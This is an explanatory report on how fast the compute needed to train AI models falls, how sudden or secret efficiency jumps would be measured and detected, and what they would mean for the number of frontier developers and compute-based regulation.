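# Sudden Gains in AI Training Efficiency: How Likely They Are and What They Would Do to the Number of Frontier Developers

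## What an efficiency jump is and how to measure one

An efficiency jump is a sudden, large fall in the amount of computation needed to train an AI model to a given level of ability. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge quantities of text. This takes so much computation that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. If one of them found a very large saving and kept it secret, it could pull ahead of rivals that own just as many chips, and laws that identify powerful models by the computation used to train them would start to miss some. How likely that is depends a good deal on what counts as a jump, and measuring one is harder than it looks.

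### Training compute and scaling laws

A language model is a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text in tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word. The model predicts each next token, and the computer adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

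*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on scaling, counts about 2 operations per parameter per token for the prediction and twice as many for working out the adjustment. That gives a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 10²³ FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros). The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI law gives the same figure as typical for a model of that size trained on a large dataset. The biggest models take more than a thousand times as much.

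Models trained with more compute generally perform better, and the relationship is regular enough that researchers describe it with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to data from past models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fitted such a curve to the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. On that curve, ten times more compute raises the log-odds of the score by 0.79. A model scoring 50% would move to about 69%, and another tenfold increase would take it to about 83%. The curve is an average, and individual models can score well above or below it.

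### Why the same ability gets cheaper to train

Training a program to label ImageNet photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute declines like this to two causes. Chips improve, so a dollar buys more operations (about twice as many every two years between 2006 and 2021), and methods improve, so the same result takes fewer operations. They argue that cheaper training lets more actors reach a given level of performance (the "access effect") and lets each actor reach a higher level for the same money (the "performance effect").

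Only better methods count towards an efficiency jump. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much such methods had reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. By 2019 a newer design, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute. It took 1/22 as many passes through the training images, and each pass took half the arithmetic.

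In language models, a good part of the saving probably comes from the training text rather than the algorithm, so the usual name, "algorithmic progress", is a little misleading. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, notes that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often machine-written text, aimed at the tasks they want the model to do well.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

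A cleaner dataset and a new network design improve different tests by different amounts, so comparing them requires a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the old method would need to do as well as the new one.

Suppose a developer's usual method, at 10²⁵ FLOP, gives a model that scores 60% on some test, and a new method scores 65% with the same compute. According to its scaling curve, the usual method would need 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach 65%, so the compute-equivalent gain is 5. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain, so the new model's effective compute is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that needed only 60% could use the new method with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the gain were also 5 at that smaller scale,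 which it may not be. Hernandez and Brown calculated effective compute the same way for the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018. Training compute had grown 300,000-fold and efficiency 25-fold, so effective compute had grown 7.5-million-fold.

A gain of 5 applies only to the test used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from OpenAI's InstructGPT, a method of tuning a model on human examples and preferences, above 3,900 for following instructions and above 130 on some other language tests, but found no gain on many more. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on compute in AI regulation, notes that effective compute also depends on the test and is harder to measure than the raw count. A developer can count the operations it ran, but to get effective compute it also has to estimate how the old method would have done at a size where nobody tried it, usually by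 training small models the old way and extrapolating.

### Catching up, pushing ahead, and running the model

"Algorithmic progress" also covers two different speeds. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains the difference most clearly. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match an ability some model already has. Frontier progress is how much better methods improve the best models, for a given growth in compute.

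Catch-up should be faster, because once a strong model exists, other developers know that it is possible, may learn how it was made, and can train smaller models on its output, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. But only a developer with access to a model like BERT can do this. Mertens and colleagues find that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, while the compute that major developers needed to reach one fixed, low score fell fiftyfold in about two years. A model that matches last year's best with far less compute is therefore evidence about catch-up, but only weak evidence that its developer could build next year's best.

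Training efficiency also differs from inference efficiency, which is the efficiency of running a finished model. Hernandez and Brown measured training because they wanted to know what systems could be produced, not what it would cost to use them. People often confuse the two. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, compares three well-known estimates of efficiency gains, all around 3x or 4x a year, and notes that one of them is about the cost of running models.

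Training compute and the cost of using a model can move in opposite directions. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its predecessor, Qwen2.5-72B, with about a tenth of the training compute, but according to the MIRI analysis it costs more to use because it writes out much longer reasoning. Part of the apparent training gain in such a model comes from extra computation that users pay for when they run it.

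### Counting a jump in years

Whether a tenfold gain in efficiency is a jump depends on how fast efficiency was already improving. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, written for a study of technologies from ships to explosives, measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a metric had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in 5, which is a jump of 95 years.

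Training efficiency multiplies each year instead of adding, so the calculation takes logarithms. If the trend improves efficiency by a factor r every year, then t years of trend produce a gain of r multiplied by itself t times. Setting that equal to the gain G and solving for t gives

years = ln(G) / ln(r)

from which one subtracts any time that has passed since the last comparable advance. Published estimates of r run from 3 to 60, as *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, reports. The years of trend in a gain then come out as follows.

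| Gain | Trend of 3× a year | Trend of 10× a year | Trend of 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 7.6 months | 3.6 months | 2 months |
| 10× | 2.1 years | 1 year | about 7 months |
| 100× | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |

Whether the newer Qwen model counts as an efficiency jump depends on the trend it is compared with. The two Qwen models came out about seven and a half months apart. If efficiency normally improves 60-fold a year, a tenfold saving over that time is roughly on schedule, so there was no jump. If it normally improves threefold a year, the newer model arrived about a year and a half early.

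Older technologies show the same sensitivity. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the steamship Great Eastern comes out around 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, and 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth was already speeding up along a hyperbola. (AI Impacts does not record anything under ten years as a discontinuity. At 3 times a year, a gain in training efficiency would have to be about 59,000-fold to qualify, so the jumps at issue here are small by historical standards, even if a lead of one or two years would matter a great deal to an AI company.)

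The estimates of 3 and 60 also differ in what they cover. The estimate of 3 covers only pre-training, the main phase of training on general text, while the estimate of 60 covers catch-up and includes everything developers do after pre-training. Anyone judging a secret gain at the frontier would want the frontier rate, which is harder to measure than the catch-up rate.

### Size, suddenness, secrecy and scale

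News of a breakthrough tends to conflate four questions: how large the gain is, how sudden it is, how private it is, and whether it works at the largest scale. The size is the compute-equivalent gain on a specific test at a specific amount of compute. The other three questions need separate evidence.

Outsiders can easily misjudge how suddenly efficiency improved. In February 2025, xAI released Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about as capable but used an estimated fraction of the compute. As the MIRI analysis says, no large efficiency gain happened in that week, although the release dates alone would suggest one, and Grok 3 may simply have used compute inefficiently. A company could also collect small improvements for two years and release them all in one model, which would make gradual progress look sudden.

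A private gain is one that a single developer has and others cannot yet use. Mertens and colleagues try to isolate it by dividing efficiency into a part that all developers share, a part specific to each company, and a remainder specific to each model. The company part is real and sometimes large, but the remainder is large too. Within the same company, models near the top of the range use compute 41 times more efficiently than models near the bottom, so one surprisingly efficient model is weak evidence that its developer has a private gain. The method also assigns each company a single efficiency level for the whole period, so a sudden private gain would mostly end up in the remainder, where it would be hard to tell from noise.

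The size of an efficiency gain can also depend on how much compute is used. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts at small scale but helps a lot at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute rather than a single number. In its comparison, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times more efficient than the older LSTM design at an easy performance target and 29 times more efficient at a harder one that took more compute. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the opposite case, ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A developer with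 a promising result from small experiments may therefore not know whether it has a jump until it has paid for a large training run.

A large efficiency gain may not stay exclusive to one developer. The Transformer's gain was large and grew with scale, but Google's researchers published the design in 2017, so other developers could soon use it too.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

A frontier developer is an organisation that can train a model within a stated distance of the best one. The distance can be a factor of compute, a gap in test scores, or a length of time, such as the catch-up lag between one developer first showing an ability and another matching it. The number of developers that qualify depends heavily on which measure is used.

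*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counts models instead of developers, but its count also depends on how "frontier" is defined. In April 2025 about 30 public models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model may pose systemic risk, and 2 had passed 10²⁶. The paper forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. If "frontier" means within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year, because that threshold rises as the largest run grows. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, favors a relative standard and would aim the rules at the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Since one company can release several of those, the number of frontier developers is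 smaller.

When a gain is private, whether a rival counts as a frontier developer can also depend on whether its distance from the leader is measured in raw or effective compute. Suppose the leader trains at 10²⁷ FLOP with a secret tenfold gain, and a rival trains at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP without it. If the frontier includes every developer within a factor of ten of the leader, the rival is inside it in raw compute, where it is about 3 times behind, but outside it in effective compute, where it is about 33 times behind.

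## Statistical estimates from past models

Most estimates of how fast training efficiency improves come from models that developers have already released. With enough models, researchers can use each one's rough training compute, test performance and release date to work out how quickly the compute needed for a given result has been falling. For language models, the central estimates range from about 2.5-fold to about 60-fold a year. Over five years, the lower rate would reduce the compute needed about a hundredfold, and the higher rate nearly 800-million-fold. Even a precise rate would not show whether progress came smoothly or in jumps.

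### Lines through the cheapest models

The simplest method is to pick a level of ability and measure how much less compute later models needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 by retraining open-source image classifiers until each one matched AlexNet's accuracy. The compute required fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown suspected that this estimate was too low, because researchers had tuned AlexNet heavily for the accuracy used as the target but had tuned the later models for the best final accuracy, not for reaching that target quickly.

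*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the MIRI analysis by Aaron Scher, applies the method to language models from 2023 to 2025. It takes compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and ability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The procedure is:

1. Choose a score, say 30.
2. Go through the models that score at least 30 in order of release, and keep each one that used less training compute than all the earlier ones.
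3. Plot the logarithm of compute against release date for the models kept, and fit a straight line.
4. Turn the slope into a yearly factor. At a score of 30, five models give a fall of 1.22 powers of ten a year, which is about 17-fold.
5. Repeat for other scores and average the slopes.

The median slope gives a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgment, gives 57, rounded to 60 in the title. Much of the gap comes from the line for a score of 45, where six models released within seven months give a factor of about 30,000 a year. Without that line, the weighted average would drop to about 25.

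Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the slopes varied so widely that the method must be unreliable. Shah also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result, but dropped this point after Scher reran the numbers without them and got 16 and 44. Taking other evidence into account, Scher estimates 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. For the year to September 2026, Scher predicted that the compute needed for a score of 65 would fall 20-fold, and Shah predicted about 13-fold. Shah thought that even a 13-fold fall would overstate real catch-up, but agreed that 3 times a year was too low.

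The choice of ability level matters in older data too. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a few such lines as a check. The compute needed to reach the level of GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, but the compute needed to reach the level of Megatron-LM, another model from 2019, halved every 14.9 months. They considered the method too sensitive to rely on and used a different one for their main results.

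### A scaling law with a time term

The alternative uses every model, whatever its score. It starts from a scaling law for a model's error in predicting text, which falls as the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D go up. It then lets each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass:

error = E + A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is the time in years since a starting date. E is the error that no model could remove, and A, B, α and β are constants that describe how fast error falls as model size and data increase. The yearly growth rates g and h measure how quickly models become more efficient at using parameters and data, respectively. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h. If g + h is 1, the compute needed for a fixed result falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, every year.

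Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023 and their errors on text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version puts g + h at almost exactly 1, so the compute needed to reach a given error halves every 8.4 months. The preprint gives a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The version published at the NeurIPS conference widens that to 2 to 22 months, equivalent to an efficiency gain of 1.5 to 64 times a year. The data also cannot separate g from h. When the estimate of one is high, the other is low, and only their sum is reasonably stable.

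Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) had already used this approach on images in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They found that the compute needed to classify ImageNet photographs halved every nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months that includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

Prediction error on Wikipedia is a narrow measure of what a chatbot can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of ability, and assumed that

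ability = k × log(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within a generation Meta used one recipe and varied the compute. That gives k = 0.168. Among the best models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year. The trouble is that k comes from only twelve models. With the Llama 2 models alone the rate is 4 times a year, with Llama 3.1 alone it is 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress at all) to 50.

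### The estimates side by side

Anson Ho, the first author of both language-model papers, reviewed the evidence again for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho's best guess is that training efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold, when the estimate covers both pre-training and the tuning that follows it. Ho warned that these numbers might change from day to day.

The newest estimate is lower, at about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. It comes from Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an October paper on whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips, which pools four estimates. The paper is mainly about inference, so its main input is the falling cost of running models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts that improvement at around 3 times a year after excluding the effects of cheaper chips and price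 competition. The other three estimates measure training but come from earlier work, so the pooled rate adds no new evidence about training and should not move anyone far from Ho's guess. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives growth rates for training compute, chip sales and chip prices but none for software efficiency.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Range |
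|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Best language models on many benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× or 57× | 2–200× (overall view) |
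| Anson Ho | All training of language models | 10× | 2–50× |
| Tadepalli | One inference and three training estimates, pooled | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

By the years-of-trend formula, a tenfold private gain is worth anywhere from seven months to more than three years across Ho's range.

### Do the best developers also use the most data?

The equation with the time term uses the same g and h for every developer, which treats them all as equally good in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out what happens when some are better than others.

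If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, the estimated rate of progress comes out too low. Their models do well for both reasons, but only data appears in the equation, so the fit attributes the whole improvement to data. If those developers instead use less data because they can win without paying for more, the fit understates the effect of data and the estimated rate comes out too high. Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. When true progress was 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

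There is some evidence for the second case. Controlled experiments, in which every model uses the same methods, put β at about 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues got about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so a β nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If the same error applied to the total, the true rate would be 12% a year instead of 2.7-fold, and a tenfold private gain would equal about two decades of progress.

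Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass. The original paper offers another explanation for its low β, which is that most of its models are small, and rival scaling laws are hard to tell apart in that range. Still, Ho described the criticism as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

One later study, by Mertens and colleagues, does give each major company its own efficiency level. It found that shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro and 11-fold on a harder mathematics test between the first and last periods studied. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the MMLU-Pro figure is roughly 3.4-fold a year, which is hard to reconcile with 12%. But this adjustment removes only lasting differences between companies. A company that saves its biggest training runs for the recipes that did best in small trials would still bias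 the result, and Whitfill's argument is about that kind of choice.

### What the savings consist of

An efficiency gain of 10 times a year seems implausible. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer design should be about a million times more efficient. Both are Transformers, and Epoch AI points out that the changes between them do not look large enough to produce a gain that size.

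Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the gain came from better training data, such as filtered and machine-written text. Microsoft relied heavily on such data for its small Phi models, which it trained largely on machine-written text. Developers also pay people for data, and Surge AI, which supplies it, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Part of the saving is an accounting effect, because when a large model writes the training text for a small one, researchers usually count only the small model's compute.

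Ho accepts much of this but doubts that it explains everything. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out models that they knew to be distilled and still estimated progress of 6 times a year. But developers often do not disclose whether they distilled a model, so that estimate may still include some distilled models. In the 2024 study, h would likewise rise whether the text got better or the algorithms learned more from the same text, so the study cannot separate the two. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds progress of only about 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed, as one would expect if data explained a good part of the larger figures.

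If Millidge is right, a private gain may well come from a dataset. This hardly affects how the gain is measured, since better data that halves the compute needed for a given result is still a twofold gain. But it makes an algorithm like the Transformer a less typical example of such a gain.

Steven Byrnes divides the savings more finely in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer and a later correction to how developers balance model size against data, add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Engineers also make the same operations run faster on a given set of chips, but these gains are limited because a chip's utilization cannot exceed 100%. Other advances, such as handling longer documents or training a model to reason at length, let models do new things and are hard to express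 as a saving.

Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2, as a rough check. It costs $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold fall comes from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), faster execution (2.5) and better data (8). Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, so the compute-equivalent gain would be about 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year. The split is a guess, and GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, but the example shows that training costs can fall by much more than training efficiency improves.

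Byrnes also argues that the 8-month halving time is partly an artifact, because it counts the growing advantage of old inventions at larger scale as new progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly argues that the estimated rate of progress, like economists' estimates of productivity growth, is whatever improvement the measured inputs do not explain, so it includes any error in how the equation treats compute.

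The estimates also account poorly for post-training, the later phase in which developers tune a model on examples, preferences and problems with checkable answers. Developers rarely publish how much compute this phase takes. Leaving it out can bias the estimated rate in either direction. A study of pre-training alone misses real gains, such as the roughly tenfold gain that Epoch AI lists from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests. A study that uses the finished model's score but counts only pre-training compute overstates the newer model's efficiency. Scher believes that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for most models in the sample, though Grok 4 is a known exception.

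Newer models may also score well because their developers trained with the benchmarks in mind, or because test questions leaked into the training text. Shah gave both as reasons to think Scher's rate is too high. Ho would lower the estimates only slightly to account for this, because models that improve on benchmarks tend to improve elsewhere too.

Ho's case for "several times a year" rests on similar results from different methods and on examples like OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With the same training compute as GPT-3, that model does much better on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, which implies an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ho co-wrote two of the main studies and Scher's compute figures come from Epoch AI's database. But the studies don't all use the same data, and several of the errors above would all have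 to inflate the estimates for the true rate for language models to be almost nothing.

### Would a jump show up in the data?

These rates are not evidence that progress was smooth, because the methods used to estimate them assume that it was. Suppose someone measures efficiency once a year, five times in all. In one history, efficiency triples every year, while in another it stays flat except for a 27-fold jump between the second and third measurements. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms gives a 3-fold yearly gain for the first history and about a 2.7-fold gain for the second, a difference too small to detect in real data.

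A jump would show in the residuals, the gaps between each model and the fitted line. Models should sit below the line just before the jump and above it for a while afterwards. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested directly for a break by letting the rate of progress differ before and after a chosen year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Only 2017 made a pronounced difference, and they concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. They also warned that they had too little data to rule out a smaller one. Their test looked for a change in the rate of progress, which differs from a one-time jump, after which progress could continue at the old rate.

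"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" directly measures one jump, the gain from the Transformer. It adds a term to its equation for models that use the Transformer and finds a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 46. That is nearly two years of progress at the paper's estimated rate. This estimate required knowing which 103 of the models in the dataset were Transformers. People outside the company couldn't make the same estimate for a secret method, because they wouldn't know which models used it.

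Another way to look for a break is to track ability itself. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the best models improved 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. In simulations, their method caught a doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the runs where nothing had changed. The break is clearer on the Epoch AI dashboard, where the index of ability has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. This is probably the best candidate in the public record for a recent jump. But it is a jump in ability, and some of it came from letting models compute for longer when they answer, which does not make training more efficient.

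A gain that only one company has would be even harder to detect. If the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found within companies follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about one model in 18 will look at least ten times more efficient than its company's average without any breakthrough. On the harder mathematics test, where the spread is 186-fold, the share is about one in eight. A run of unusually efficient models from one company, all after a certain date, would be much better evidence than a single one. Outsiders would need to know how much compute each model used to find such a run, and for the leading companies they often do not. Scher's analysis omits OpenAI's o1, one of those first reasoning models, for that reason.

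## Controlled experiments on where the gains came from

Researchers can test which methods saved compute by training two models that differ in a single respect and comparing them. Released models differ in too many ways to show this. The test models are usually thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, because every comparison requires at least one extra training run. The results suggest that most past progress came from a few inventions whose gains grew as developers used more compute.

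### Taking a recipe apart

An ablation removes one component from a training recipe, or swaps it for an older version, and leaves everything else unchanged. Researchers train models with the original and altered recipes and measure how much compute each needs to reach the same prediction error, or loss. The ratio of the two amounts is the component's compute-equivalent gain.

Gundlach and colleagues did this for the main changes to language models over the past decade, using a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and a target error of 5.3. This is an easy target, since they estimated the lowest possible error on their text at about 1.9. They tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, separately for each version, because bad tuning would make the missing component look more valuable than it is.

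| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.7–1.9× |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to mark the order of tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09× |
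| Newer schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05× |

These gains are small, and combining them yields less than their product. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with four of the components reverted at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be about 3.5 times more efficient, but it was only 1.33 times more efficient when they compared fitted curves, or 2.7 times when they compared individual training runs. When they included the move from LSTMs to Transformers, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times. They suggest that the parts of a modern recipe work better together, so removing one does more damage than it would have done in an older design.

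The shortfall is sometimes smaller. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson and colleagues added three improvements to a model with about 50 million parameters and measured a combined gain of 3.5-fold, compared with 3.7-fold from multiplying the separate gains. But a company that has tested each of its secret improvements alone could easily overestimate their combined gain. Ten improvements of 1.2-fold each would multiply to 6.2-fold, but the gain in a real model might be much smaller. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing a method tend to report larger gains than later comparisons do.

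### From a single gain to a curve

An ablation at one size measures the gain only at that size, while a scaling experiment trains each version at several sizes and fits a curve of error against compute to show how the gain changes with compute.

AI developers use such experiments to decide what goes into their models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the procedure for Beam, a model that uses about 23 billion of its parameters for each token. The company tests every proposed change on a "ladder" of smaller models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and compares the results with a curve fitted to its existing recipe:

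error = a × C^b + c

Here C is training compute, c is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and b is negative, so error falls as compute rises. If a changed recipe reaches error L with compute C, inverting the curve gives the compute that the old recipe would have needed. Dividing by C gives the gain:

gain = (1 / C) × ((L − c) / a)^(1/b)

Reflection AI treats anything within 5% as noise and accepts a change only if it helps reliably across the ladder. It also occasionally trains the next-largest model with many changes at once, which shows whether they interfere with each other.

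Suppose the old and new methods have the same exponent. On a logarithmic plot their curves are parallel, and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method's curve is steeper, the gain grows with compute. Writing each curve as error = E + A / C^α, and solving for the compute the old method would need to match the new one, gives

gain = K × C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

where C is the compute used with the new method and K is a constant that depends on the two values of A.

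Gundlach and colleagues trained modern Transformers at twelve sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs at sixteen sizes, up to 20.5 million, all on web text split into 128-token pieces. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. By the formula above, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. That advantage rose from 7.9 to 29 in the experiments, and extending the curves to the compute of leading models in 2017 gives about 77.

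For the later improvements to the Transformer, however, Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as constant, because the retro version's exponent of 0.089 was close to the modern version's 0.093. This is an approximation, since even that small difference would double the gain over seven powers of ten.

### What the Transformer and Chinchilla changed

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size list of numbers as its memory. At each token, learned "gates" control which numbers to erase, which to add and which to pass on. Information from 100 tokens ago is available only if it is still in that memory after 100 updates.

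A Transformer lets each token draw directly on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values using those weights. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

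The Transformer can also process all the tokens in a training text at once, while an LSTM has to process them in order. Sanderson and colleagues consider this the Transformer's key benefit. Parallel processing saves time but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it doesn't count directly towards a compute-equivalent gain. It matters indirectly because it made much larger training runs practical, and the steeper curve helps most in those runs.

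The other big gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the two should grow at about the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that Chinchilla outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used the same compute but a quarter of the data.

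Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from DeepMind's published scaling law instead of training models. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule calls for about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, while DeepMind's law calls for about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. A model that follows DeepMind's law can match the error of one that follows Kaplan's rule with 3.7 times less compute. The same formula shows the gain growing with scale, from almost none at 10¹⁹ FLOP to about 46 times at 10²⁵ FLOP.

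Combining the individual gains, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training efficiency improved about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023. They measure each gain's share of the total on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

| Source of the gain | Size at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |

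The first two changes account for 88%. The total is about 2.1-fold a year, compared with the 2.7-fold that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from published models. For someone training at only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the decade's progress could have been as little as 20-fold, less than chips improved over ten years.

### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The most serious problem is extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the first version of the study used LSTM runs below 10¹⁷ FLOP to infer gains at up to 10²³ FLOP. The revised version stops at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for 2023, still about five orders of magnitude above the LSTM data. By comparison, Reflection AI's last step, from 6 to 23 billion active parameters, would increase compute only about fifteenfold if the number of tokens per parameter stayed the same.

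Small inaccuracies in the exponents can greatly change the total gain over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues tried making the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger. If the curves keep their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485× to 35,860×. If the constants in the fitted equations stay fixed, it ranges from 17× to 2.16 million×, although this test also changes the errors that the experiments measured directly. The Transformer and Chinchilla together provide most of the gain in both tests, so their large combined share is better established than the size of the total gain.

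The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because developers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. Better settings could narrow the gap or even change its slope. They saw a similar case in plain gradient descent, which people long thought far inferior to Adam (the basis of AdamW) for Transformers until others found settings that made the difference small.

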